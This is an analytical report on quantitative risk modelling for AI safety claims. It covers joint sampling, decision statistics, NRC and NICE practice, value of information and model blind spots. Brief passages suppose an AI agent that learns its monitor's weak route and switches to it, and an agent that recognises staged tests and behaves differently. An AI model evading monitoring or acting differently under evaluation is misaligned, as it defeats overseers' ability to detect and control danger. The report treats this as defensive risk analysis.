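Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of that level could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall is an artefact of the fitted distributions. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean. In the PERT example above, a best guess of 10 with limits of 1 and 100 gave a mean of 23.5. If an expert raises the best guess to 12 to account for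 AI but sets limits of 6 and 18, the mean falls to 12, about half its baseline value.

Two pairs of scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI lets attackers shift to larger targets. For ransomware, the numbers of attackers and successful attacks grew mainly for small firms. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

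Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the change in mean risk, rather than the variance, among the factors. They worked with logarithms, so each factor's share depends only on how much it was multiplied. For example, if AI doubled the number of actors and raised attempts per actor by 20%, the chance of success by 50% and damage by 10%, the shares would be 50%, 13%, 29% and 7%. In the actual results, no factor dominated across the scenarios, and the same factor could be crucial in one and almost irrelevant in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the most important factor. Some shares were negative, often because of the same narrowing of ranges.

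The distributions of expected damage widened in almost every scenario as AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta to measure how much each of four factors contributed to the spread. All four had broadly similar values, and no single factor explained the spread.

This does not necessarily mean that the four factors are equally uncertain. Each draw uses one expert throughout, so a high number of attackers suggests that the draw came from a pessimist, whose other estimates are probably high too. Each factor's delta therefore includes some of the general disagreement between experts, which would tend to make the four deltas more alike. If that disagreement is the main source of the spread, studying any one factor would be useful mainly for showing which expert to believe.

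### Human and simulated experts

The two kinds of expert can be compared only for ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and by no more than 15%. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack differed more, with the simulated estimates up to 70% lower.

Multiplying the three quantities compounds these differences. If two of them are 70% lower, the product is 11 times lower, and if all three are, it is 37 times lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much higher than the simulated experts' at both levels of AI, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts, on whom eight of the nine scenarios depend, may be systematically underestimating total risk.

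The human experts' distribution was also more skewed. As in the worked model, a minority of very high draws pulled up the mean, in this case to above the 75th percentile. Because there were only nine experts and each draw used just one of them, two or three people could largely determine the mean.

The human experts were not necessarily right. They were a convenience sample, and some of their answers were odd. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts evidently took disagreement with the group into account much more than others did.

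The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because all five ran on the same language model. They sometimes estimated that AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although they had been told it could solve all the easier tasks too. The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, as one would expect, since they had never seen such a system. The simulated experts showed no such pattern in this scenario, and their uncertainty was lowest for the AI of October 2025. Their narrow ranges are therefore weak evidence that the risk is well understood.

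Earlier tests were more favourable. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts responded sensibly to changes in the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and that their estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. In the paper on cyber attacks, they advise against using the exact figures for decisions but suggest the relative results may help set priorities. The relative results also warrant some caution, because the fall in two scenarios comes partly from the shape of the ranges.

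### Adding safeguards to the cyber models

The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, either because they have defeated its safeguards or because they use a modified model whose weights are public. A developer therefore cannot use the results directly to argue that its own safeguards are good enough. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker obtains access, and say they left this factor out because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards.

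A single probability would leave out the delays that Clymer and colleagues measure. An attacker who gets access after three months would count as a success, although he may no longer have the time or patience for the attack itself. A combined simulation could draw the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success from expert distributions, and the time lost to safeguards from the red team's results. It would then give distributions for the uplift and for the number of days between a collapse of the safeguards and the crossing of the threshold. The developer could use these to estimate how likely it is that one month is too slow.

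## Deciding from a distribution whether the safety claim holds

A developer who has simulated the risk still has to choose which feature of the distribution to compare with the threshold. In the worked model with independent parameters, the choice reverses the verdict:

| Statistic | Value of $R$ | Compared with the threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01 | Passes |
| Mean | 0.068 | Passes |
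| 95th percentile | 0.25 | Fails |

Requiring the 95th percentile to be below 0.1 is the same as requiring the probability of exceeding 0.1 to be below 5%, and here that probability is 12%. A developer who chooses the statistic after seeing the results can pick whichever one passes, so the rule needs to be set before anyone runs the simulation.

### The mean, for losses that add up

The mean suits a decision-maker who faces many similar risks and cares about the total. Suppose a regulator approves 100 systems, each with the same distribution of $R$ as the worked model. She should expect 6.8 serious incidents a year in total, although the medians add up to only one. If the uncertainties are independent, about 12 systems are above the threshold and cause most of the incidents. If all 100 systems run on the same AI model and share a single unknown $R$, she should still expect 6.8, but the true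 long-run total is as likely to be below one a year as above it, and has a 5% chance of being above 25.

The mean depends heavily on the upper tail, the part of the distribution the developer knows least about. If each parameter's 95th percentile were six times its median instead of five, the mean would rise from 0.068 to 0.107 and the claim would fail. Few developers could tell from their evidence which ratio was right. A correlation between capability and the miss rate can also push the mean over the threshold, as an earlier section showed.

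The safety case claims that the true $R$ is below 0.1. A mean below 0.1 doesn't establish that, and the developer can be only 88% confident of it.

### A high percentile, for harm that cannot be undone

The main argument for a limit on the exceedance probability is that some harm is irreversible. If incidents are recoverable, a true rate of five a year would become obvious within months, and the developer could shut the system down. If the harm is irreversible, waiting for an incident is too late, so she needs to be confident about the rate before deployment.

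The choice of limit is a matter of judgement. If the uncertainty stayed the same, the developer would have to reduce the median risk from 0.01 to 0.004 to meet a limit of 5%, or to about 0.001 to meet a limit of 1%.

A percentile does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. A system with a 4% chance of causing ten incidents a year, and otherwise none, has a 95th percentile of zero, so it passes, although its mean is 0.4. A second system has a 10% chance of causing 0.11 incidents a year and otherwise causes 0.001. It fails, although its mean is only 0.012. Hardly anyone would prefer the first system. Requiring both the mean and the 95th percentile to be below the threshold would reject the first system, but it would still reject the second.

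### A safety margin, when nobody trusts the distributions

A developer may have so little basis for her distributions that a percentile calculated from them is meaningless. In that case, she can instead require the base result to be below the threshold by a fixed factor. This requirement is easy to check, and she cannot meet it by quietly narrowing a distribution.

The right size for a safety margin depends on the uncertainty in the parameters, even if the analyst chose to use a margin to avoid describing that uncertainty. In the worked model, a tenfold margin corresponds to an exceedance probability of 12%, a 25-fold margin to 5% and a 95-fold margin to 1%. If only one of the four parameters were uncertain, a fivefold margin would be enough to reach 5%. A margin borrowed from a system with fewer uncertain parameters can therefore be much too small.

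*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* reports that five safety-critical industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) all combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. Touzet and colleagues would like the same for AI, but current systems are too opaque to provide strong guarantees, so they call for research into AI that developers can prove is safe.

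### How the US nuclear regulator uses the mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed rule for comparing an uncertain risk with a limit. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* is a guide for power plants that want to change something their licence depends on, such as how often they test certain valves. The plant calculates how much the change would raise its core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the core:

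| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than $10^{-6}$ | Considers it, normally without needing the plant's total |
| $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below $10^{-4}$ |
| More than $10^{-5}$ | Would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early on. The plant has to meet both sets.

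The plant first compares these limits with means, taken from the distributions it gets by carrying its parameter uncertainties through the model. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain the use of means in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment). The NRC wrote its safety goals with means in mind, the approach is simple and fits classical decision theory, and a mean partly reflects the uncertainty because a wider distribution usually raises it. The authors acknowledge that no single number captures everything in a distribution.

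They also cite a 1997 NRC paper which says that the mean typically falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles in reactor studies. A plant whose mean is at a limit therefore has a 20–30% chance of being above it. The worked model's 12% chance of exceeding the limit looks fairly good by that standard, but an AI developer who borrows the rule should check that her uncertainty is similar to that in reactor studies. If the distribution is lognormal, a mean in that percentile range implies a 95th percentile about 6 to 16 times the median, compared with 25 times in the worked model.

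Comparing the mean with the limit is only the first step. The NRC calls its boundaries indicative, and its reviewers examine a request more closely as the results approach them. If a result is far below the limit, a simple bounding calculation may be enough.

The guide also treats uncertainty about a parameter differently from uncertainty about the form of the model. Plant operators handle parameter uncertainty by joint sampling. For model uncertainty, they replace a doubtful assumption with a reasonable alternative, one that specialists broadly accept and that has at least as sound a technical basis, and check that the result still meets the guidelines. The NRC thus uses both of the methods compared here. An AI developer could do the same by sampling her four parameters jointly, then repeating the whole simulation with the dependence or the monitoring formula changed.

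A plant operator who lacks confidence in the analysis can also limit how widely the change is applied. The developer in the worked model has a similar option because she controls the scale of deployment. If she capped deployment at 60 million tasks a year, the exceedance probability would fall to just under 5%, even without new evidence about the other three parameters.

The NRC's 2017 guidance was still the latest edition on its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* page in August 2026. That month the agency asked for comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which would help its staff review both probabilistic assessments and other systematic evaluations of risk.

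### Whether to make joint analysis compulsory

Some regulators require joint sampling. For example, a US regulation on radioactive waste disposal, 40 CFR 194.55, requires applicants to give every uncertain parameter a probability distribution and to draw random samples from the entire range of each distribution, according to the text reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller.

In the early 2000s, health economists argued about whether to require joint probabilistic analysis, which they call probabilistic sensitivity analysis. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, changed its guidance to require this analysis with every cost-effectiveness model submitted. Claxton, Sculpher and McCabe (2005) defended the requirement in *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment*, describing the analysis in their subtitle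 as "not an optional extra".

Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2006) argue in *Probabilistic analysis and computationally expensive models* that a decision-maker needs both the expected net benefit of a treatment and an estimate of how uncertain the decision is. Running the model once on best guesses gives no estimate of the uncertainty, and if the model is nonlinear, it may also give the wrong expected value, as it does in the worked model.

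Griffin and colleagues took seriously the objection that some models are too slow for probabilistic analysis. A patient-level simulation follows simulated patients one at a time. If it needs 10,000 patients to give a stable answer and the analyst wants to run 1,000 sets of parameter values, it has to follow ten million patients. In its 2022 methods manual, NICE still prefers results from a probabilistic analysis where possible, but makes an exception for linear models. The exception makes sense for the expected value, because running a linear model with each parameter at its mean gives the exact mean result.

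Most AI risk models are short formulas, so computing time is a weak excuse for skipping a joint analysis. A stronger excuse is the lack of evidence for the distributions. New medicines usually come with trial data, while an AI developer may have only expert opinion about how often her agent will attempt something dangerous. Requiring a joint analysis would at least make her write that opinion down.

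### The EU Code and developers' own frameworks

Developers of the most advanced models can sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to modelling systemic risks and estimating their probability and severity. They may express an estimate as a probability distribution, a risk score or a verbal rating, so they do not have to do a joint analysis.

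The Code also asks for "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code does not define the term and that researchers do not agree on which methods qualify. Developers who sign the Code therefore have a good deal of freedom in how they calculate the risk.

Commitment 4, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to specify acceptance criteria, determine whether the risks are acceptable, and use the answer to decide whether to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the criteria are measurable tiers based on what the model can do. Developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, but they must choose it in advance, which prevents them from relaxing it just before a release.

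A tier based on capability limits one parameter instead of the risk. In the worked model, that parameter would be $s$, the chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds. With the other three parameters at their base values, the claim holds for any $s$ below 0.5. If those three are uncertain and the developer accepts a 5% exceedance probability, $s$ can be no higher than 0.031, which is below her current best guess of 0.05. A tier set by one-at-a-time analysis could therefore be 16 times too lenient. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment, but it does not specify how large the margin should be.

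Developers' own frameworks have not filled this gap. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably, and several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. SaferAI recommends stating the tolerance as a probability and a severity, then adding a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

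A company cannot say how confident it is of staying below a limit it has not quantified. Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that it was less confident in one of its ratings is an example. Vague limits may also have legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but the SaferAI assessment notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

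SaferAI scored the commitments in the documents, and a company may do more in practice than it has written down. Touzet and colleagues suggest that one way to reduce the discretion is for developers to build the risk models, independent experts to audit them, and regulators to compare the results with thresholds that society has set in advance.

### What a measurement could change

A developer whose claim fails can look for better evidence instead of changing the system. Value-of-information analysis helps her decide which evidence is worth buying. She imagines learning the true value of one parameter while the others stay uncertain, and works out what she would then decide. For the miss rate $u$ in the worked model:

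| Miss rate, if she learned it exactly | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| Not measured | 12% |
| 0.004 (5th percentile) | 1% |
| 0.02 (median) | 9% |
| 0.1 (95th percentile) | 34% |

The developer combines the two methods by changing one parameter at a time, as in a tornado diagram, and computing each result from a joint distribution of the other three. At a miss rate of 0.1, which passed the original one-at-a-time test, the claim now has about a one in three chance of being false.

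The exceedance probability averaged over all possible values of $u$ is still 12%. A measurement therefore can't be expected to make the system look safer, and a developer who reports only the favorable measurements misleads her readers.

A measurement is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. Whether one would depends on the decision rule:

| Rule | Verdict now | Miss rate at which the verdict changes | Chance that learning $u$ changes it |
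|---|---|---|---|
| Median below 0.1 | Pass | Above 0.2 | 1% |
| Mean below 0.1 | Pass | Above 0.048 | 19% |
| Exceedance probability below 10% | Fail | Below 0.023 | 55% |
| Exceedance probability below 5% | Fail | Below 0.012 | 31% |
| Exceedance probability below 1% | Fail | Below 0.004 | 5% |

If the limit is 10%, the developer should almost certainly measure the miss rate, since even confirming her best guess would be enough to pass. The measurement would probably be wasted if the limit is 1%, and she would do better to improve the monitor. She could not have learned this from the first-order Sobol index of $u$ for $R$, because the index is the same whichever rule she uses.

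To decide how much to spend, she needs to put a value on the outcomes. Suppose deployment is worth $10 million a year and each serious incident costs $100 million. Deployment is then worthwhile when the mean of $R$ is below 0.1. The mean is now 0.068, so she expects to gain $3.2 million a year. There is a 19% chance that the miss rate is above 0.048. If she learned that it was, she would cancel, avoiding an average loss of $9.4 million a year. She should therefore pay at most about $1.8 million for each year of deployment to learn the miss rate exactly. Knowing all four parameters exactly would be worth about $4.1 million.

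A real test is worth less, because it leaves some uncertainty about $u$. Suppose the limit on the exceedance probability is 5% and the developer can stage only ten dangerous attempts. The best possible result, which has a 76% chance, is that the monitor misses none of them. That would reduce the exceedance probability only to about 9%. No result could make the claim pass, so the test is worth nothing for this decision. Even fifty attempts without a miss would leave the probability at about 5.5%, and the developer would need about sixty to meet the limit.

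## What a joint simulation leaves out

Sixty staged attempts without a miss would be enough for the developer's claim to meet a 5% limit, but only if the rest of the worked model is correct. A joint simulation reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst put into it. If a range is in the wrong place or the formula lacks a term, all 10,000 draws will repeat the mistake. One-at-a-time analysis usually has the same weakness, because it runs the same formula on the same ranges.

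### Ranges that miss the truth

The US Department of Energy planned to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Its safety assessment depended heavily on the percolation rate, which is how fast water seeps down through the rock, because water corrodes the containers and carries the waste away. Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity auditing*, a seminar for the European Commission, cited the assessment as an example of a "type III error", which means analysing the wrong problem. The analysts had assumed a rate of 0.02 to 1 mm a year. Saltelli argued that their sensitivity analysis was useless if the true rate was about 3,000 mm a year.

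The low figures are roughly what the analysts assumed. EPA's *Current Information Regarding Ground Water Flow and Radionuclide Transport* gives two averages from the department's 1995 assessment: 0.02 mm a year through the rock above the repository if the water flows straight down, and 1.2 mm over a wider area. Newer estimates were around 5 mm, ranging from 1 to 10, and Bodvarsson's *Water Flow in the Unsaturated Zone at Yucca Mountain* (2003) also gives an average of about 5. So the true average was probably about five times the top of the range that Saltelli quotes.

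The 3,000 mm figure looks like the speed at which water moves down through the rock. It cannot be an average percolation rate, because the mountain gets only about 165 mm of rain and snow a year, according to *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal* (Tyler, 2020). In 1997 researchers reported chlorine-36 from nuclear weapons tests in rock at the depth of the planned repository, which implied that some of the water there was less than 50 years old. To descend 200 metres in 50 years, water has to move at 4,000 mm a year.

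A percolation rate measures volume, as rainfall does. To get the water's speed, an analyst divides the rate by the share of the rock's volume that the water moves through. If 5 mm a year seeps through pores that make up 10% of the rock, the water moves at 50 mm a year and takes 6,000 years to descend 300 metres. If the same 5 mm runs through cracks that make up 0.1% of the rock, the water moves at 5 metres a year and takes 60 years.

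A wider range of percolation rates would have solved one of the Yucca Mountain analysts' problems, but it would not have corrected the early assumption that water travelled through the body of the rock instead of its fractures. For water to move 5 metres a year through the pores in the example, the model would need 500 mm of percolation a year, three times the precipitation on the mountain.

The existence of the fast water remains in dispute. In *Chlorine-36 Validation Studies at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, Paces, Neymark and colleagues (2003) set out to check the earlier readings. Tyler recounts that teams from several institutions continued testing old and new samples until 2006, when funding ended without a resolution. Some results supported the original finding and others did not. Modellers added fast paths to most of their models anyway, which seems sensible because nobody could rule them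 out.

An analyst who suspects that her ranges are too narrow can at least widen them and recalculate. Suppose each parameter in the worked model is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction instead of five. The developer's "90%" ranges then contain the true value only 75% of the time, and the exceedance probability is about 20% instead of 12%. Her one-at-a-time tests were also too lenient, because the correct high value for each parameter would give $R = 0.1$, exactly at the threshold. The break-even values would not change, because calculating them does not require a range.

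### Pathways that nobody modelled

In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on WASH-1400, the reactor study that had pioneered joint sampling. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the error bounds were generally greatly understated. It blamed thin data in some cases, questionable statistical procedures, and the analysts' inability to quantify common-cause failures. It also noted that nobody can prove a set of fault trees complete. The group still considered the approach sound and wanted the commission to use it more.

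A missing pathway is a particular problem because it normally makes the model understate the risk. Suppose the agent in the worked model can also cause harm through a channel that the monitor doesn't cover, at a rate of 0.05 incidents a year. The total then exceeds 0.1 whenever the modelled part exceeds 0.05, which has a probability of 21%. Neither joint sampling nor a tornado diagram would reveal this.

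The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop on AI risk modelling thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the pathways by which AI could do harm. Such estimates can still help developers compare safeguards, but they are poorly suited to showing that risk is below a threshold. Strictly, they are lower bounds only if the analyst hasn't overestimated the risk from the pathways she included.

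A more systematic search can shrink the gap. In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has the means to do and the areas of society it could affect. They trace pathways forward from the system and backward from possible harms, so they don't depend on a list of attacks that people already talk about. Protections that work even when nobody foresaw the pathway can also help. A cap on deployment, for instance, limits every kind of incident that becomes more common as the number of tasks grows.

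### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to count such mistakes in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*. They were concerned with arguments that a disaster, such as one caused by a particle collider, is extremely unlikely. If $X$ is the event that the true risk is above the threshold and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

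$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is flawed. The simulation gives only $P(X \mid A)$. In the worked model this is 12%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and that the exceedance probability would then be 50%. The total is

$$0.9 \times 0.12 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.158$$

or about 16%.

That is a modest change, but the second term matters more as the first one shrinks. If the developer improved the monitoring until the simulation gave an exceedance probability of one in a million, the total would still be 5%, and no further improvement within the model could lower it. To meet a limit of 1%, she would have to bring the chance that the model is wrong below 2%, by having outsiders check it or testing its assumptions. The same formula applies to a one-at-a-time pass, which also assumes that the model is right.

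Both new numbers are guesses. The simulation doesn't determine the 10%, and "wrong" could mean anything from a coding error to a missing pathway. The developer can make part of the guess concrete by writing down alternative models and weighting them. Earlier calculations gave exceedance probabilities of 12% for the basic model, 16% with correlated capability and monitoring, and 41% with limited review capacity. If she gives them weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, the average is again about 16%. She should also report the three separate results, because the average hides the fact that one plausible model gives a much higher probability than the others.

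Jackson and colleagues favour using several models. In weather forecasting, researchers weight each model by how well it has predicted past outcomes, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic AI risks, so the weights would have to come from judgement. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement about which safeguard works best may be more useful than agreement about the amount of risk, and it is probably more realistic to hope for. But agreement is weak evidence if every team has left out the same thing.

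### Distributions that claim too much

The worked model treats each parameter as lognormal, and the developer may have no evidence for that shape. One-at-a-time analysis avoids this objection, since it needs no distributions. An analyst who still wants probabilities can use a probability box, a method that the risk analyst Scott Ferson and his colleagues did much to develop. Instead of one cumulative distribution for a parameter, she specifies a lower curve $\underline{F}$ and an upper curve $\overline{F}$:

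$$\underline{F}(x) \le P(u \le x) \le \overline{F}(x)$$

Any distribution between the two curves is allowed.

Suppose the developer trusts her three percentiles for the miss rate $u$, which are 0.004, 0.02 and 0.1, but nothing else about its distribution. The most dangerous distribution that fits them puts every value as high as it can go: a 5% chance of 0.004, a 45% chance of 0.02, a 45% chance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of 1. The safest one puts every value as low as possible, at 0, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.1 with the same chances. She calculates the exceedance probability for both, and can then do the same for all four parameters:

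| What the analyst assumes | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| Lognormal distributions for all four parameters | 12% |
| Only the three percentiles for $u$, lognormal for the rest | 6–23% |
| Only the three percentiles for all four | 0.3–65% |

These figures still assume independence. Without it the ranges would be wider, as with the earlier bounds under unknown dependence.

The method is useful in the middle row. If the limit is 5%, the claim fails whatever the shape of the distribution for $u$, so nobody needs to argue about the shape. If the limit is 10%, the verdict depends on the shape, and the developer knows that she needs better evidence. The result in the last row is valid but of little use, because a regulator cannot act on it and the developer would still have to defend some assumptions about the distributions.

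Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation developed, starts with the options being considered. The analyst runs each option through thousands of combinations of parameter values without claiming to know how likely they are. She then searches for simple conditions that describe when an option fails, and looks for another option that fails in fewer combinations or less badly.

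In the worked model, the developer could compare full deployment with a cap of 20 million tasks a year. With $a$ at its base value and $s$ at 0.25, the claim fails under full deployment if the miss rate exceeds 4%, and under the cap only if it exceeds 20%. She can then ask whether the monitor might miss more than 4% of attempts by a capable agent, which she can partly test, instead of arguing about distributions.

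The drawback is that she no longer has an exceedance probability to compare with a limit. Somebody still has to judge whether the failure conditions are plausible, and may end up using a probability to do so. Considering safety alone would always favour the smaller deployment, so she also has to weigh the benefits lost to the cap. The search uses the same formula as the simulation, so it will not find a failure that the formula cannot produce.

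### Weak numbers behind a precise result

Saltelli and several colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, in which an auditor looks beyond the calculation to examine where the inputs came from, who chose the model and why. The auditor also looks for unstated assumptions, checks whether anyone has shrunk or inflated the uncertainty to suit a conclusion, and considers whether the model addresses the question that matters to the people affected.

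Saltelli borrows a test from the economist Edward Leamer, under which a conclusion is sturdy only if the set of assumptions considered is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. The worked model's 90% range for $R$ runs from 0.0004 to 0.25, a factor of 625. Quoting the exceedance probability as 11.96% would conceal how little the developer knows. An auditor would also ask why the number of tasks, which the developer can count and control, has the same fivefold range as the share of tasks with a dangerous attempt, which she can barely observe.

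Tyler describes how the Department of Energy dropped its model of infiltration at Yucca Mountain in 2005 after problems with the model's quality-assurance records, and commissioned another. The new model took its soil properties from a nuclear site in Washington State, although researchers had collected soil data at Yucca Mountain. It produced infiltration rates that were generally higher than earlier ones, so the modellers applied a statistical adjustment to bring them closer to the earlier rates. A federal review board considered the modelling approach sound but found no strong technical basis for the adjustment. A sensitivity analysis of the final numbers could not have revealed where the soil data came from.

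Auditing produces no number and depends on the auditor's judgement, and a determined critic can always find another assumption to question. Saltelli's slides include a warning about this. In 2006 the White House budget office proposed that influential risk assessments should include a sensitivity analysis, and an opponent objected that the plan's real aim was to slow regulation in the name of transparency. An audit is more likely to help if both sides agree beforehand which decision it should inform. One-at-a-time results need auditing too, though a reader can redo their arithmetic by hand.

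### Opponents who adapt

Unlike rock, an attacker might change its behaviour after someone publishes a safety assessment, and so might an AI agent that has learned how its monitor works. Suppose 98% of dangerous attempts in the worked model take an ordinary route, where the monitor misses 1%, and the other 2% take an unusual route, where it misses 51%. The average miss rate is then the base value of 2%. If every attempt switches to the unusual route, the miss rate rises to 51% and $R$ rises from 0.01 to about 0.26.

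The developer's distribution for $u$ assigned a probability of only about 1 in 2,000 to a miss rate above 51%. That may have fairly described her uncertainty about the average as long as the mix of attempts stayed the same, but the distribution was not meant to cover a deliberate change in the mix. One-at-a-time analysis fails in the same way, since its high value for $u$ is 0.1.

She can replace the average miss rate with the highest miss rate of any route, since that route is the opponent's best option. This is too pessimistic if the opponent never finds that route, and it requires her to have found it herself. But using the highest rate can change her priorities. Reducing the miss rate on the unusual route from 51% to 3% would only halve the average, from 2% to about 1%, which looks like a minor gain. Against an opponent who switches routes, it lowers the risk from 0.26 to 0.015. Adaptation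 can also work in the developer's favour, for example if attackers who hear about the safeguards give up.

Most current AI risk models represent one likely attack against a fixed defence, whereas a real attack may last for weeks while both sides respond to each other. Jackson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem of model structure. Modellers could add responses at each point in time, or simulate attackers and defenders as separate decision-makers, but this adds many parameters that nobody has measured. They could also keep the models simple and replace them often, although the workshop's participants doubted that the field has the resources. Participants were also concerned about evaluation awareness. If an agent can tell that a dangerous attempt is staged, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to the miss rate in deployment.

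### What the 2026 workshop left open

The workshop's 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance did not agree on which kind of model suits which AI risk (Jackson and colleagues, September 2026). Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other structures rest on different assumptions about how harm develops, so two groups that model the same scenario may produce results that are hard to compare.

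The experts also did not settle how detailed a model should be. Jackson and colleagues think the usual assumption that parameters are independent is rarely justified, but estimating the correlations introduces new uncertain numbers, which may defeat the purpose. They therefore prefer to keep models small. This is reasonable where data are scarce, though merging parameters hides a dependence as often as it removes one.

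Validation is harder still. Modellers would normally compare predictions with outcomes, but the catastrophes in question have not happened, and the aim is to prevent them. Even for ordinary cyber attacks, estimates of the damage vary widely. As attackers come to use AI routinely, modellers will also find it harder to establish how well attackers would have done without it, which they need to know to estimate what AI adds.

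A partial substitute is to check whether the ranking of the parameters stays the same when different experts supply the inputs, for example by comparing Shapley values. Jackson and colleagues state clearly that such stability does not establish accuracy. In the worked model, if all four medians were ten times too low, the true $R$ would be ten thousand times the estimate, yet each parameter's Shapley value would still be 25%.

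Testing parts of a model seems more promising. Researchers can give novices access to an AI system in a controlled trial, measure how much better they do at one step of an attack, and compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. The developer in the worked model could test $s$ and $u$ in a similar way. Testing $a$ would be much harder because dangerous attempts are so rare.

The participants thought tracking assumptions was more tractable. This means recording the evidence for each parameter and how much confidence it deserves, then watching for news that would undermine it. Risk analysts have long kept such lists. TRW's *Total System Performance Assessment* (1995), the Yucca Mountain assessment that used the low infiltration figures, has a section on conceptual assumptions that the analysts had not evaluated. But a list is of little use unless somebody has the access and authority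 to act on it, and the workshop did not settle who that should be.

It also reached no consensus on how often to update a model, though participants generally wanted new evidence, and not only a scheduled date, to trigger updates. In the worked model, the record for the miss rate might include its basis, fifty staged attempts by the current version of the agent. Releasing a more capable version would then prompt an immediate review of the estimate, even if the next scheduled review were eleven months away.
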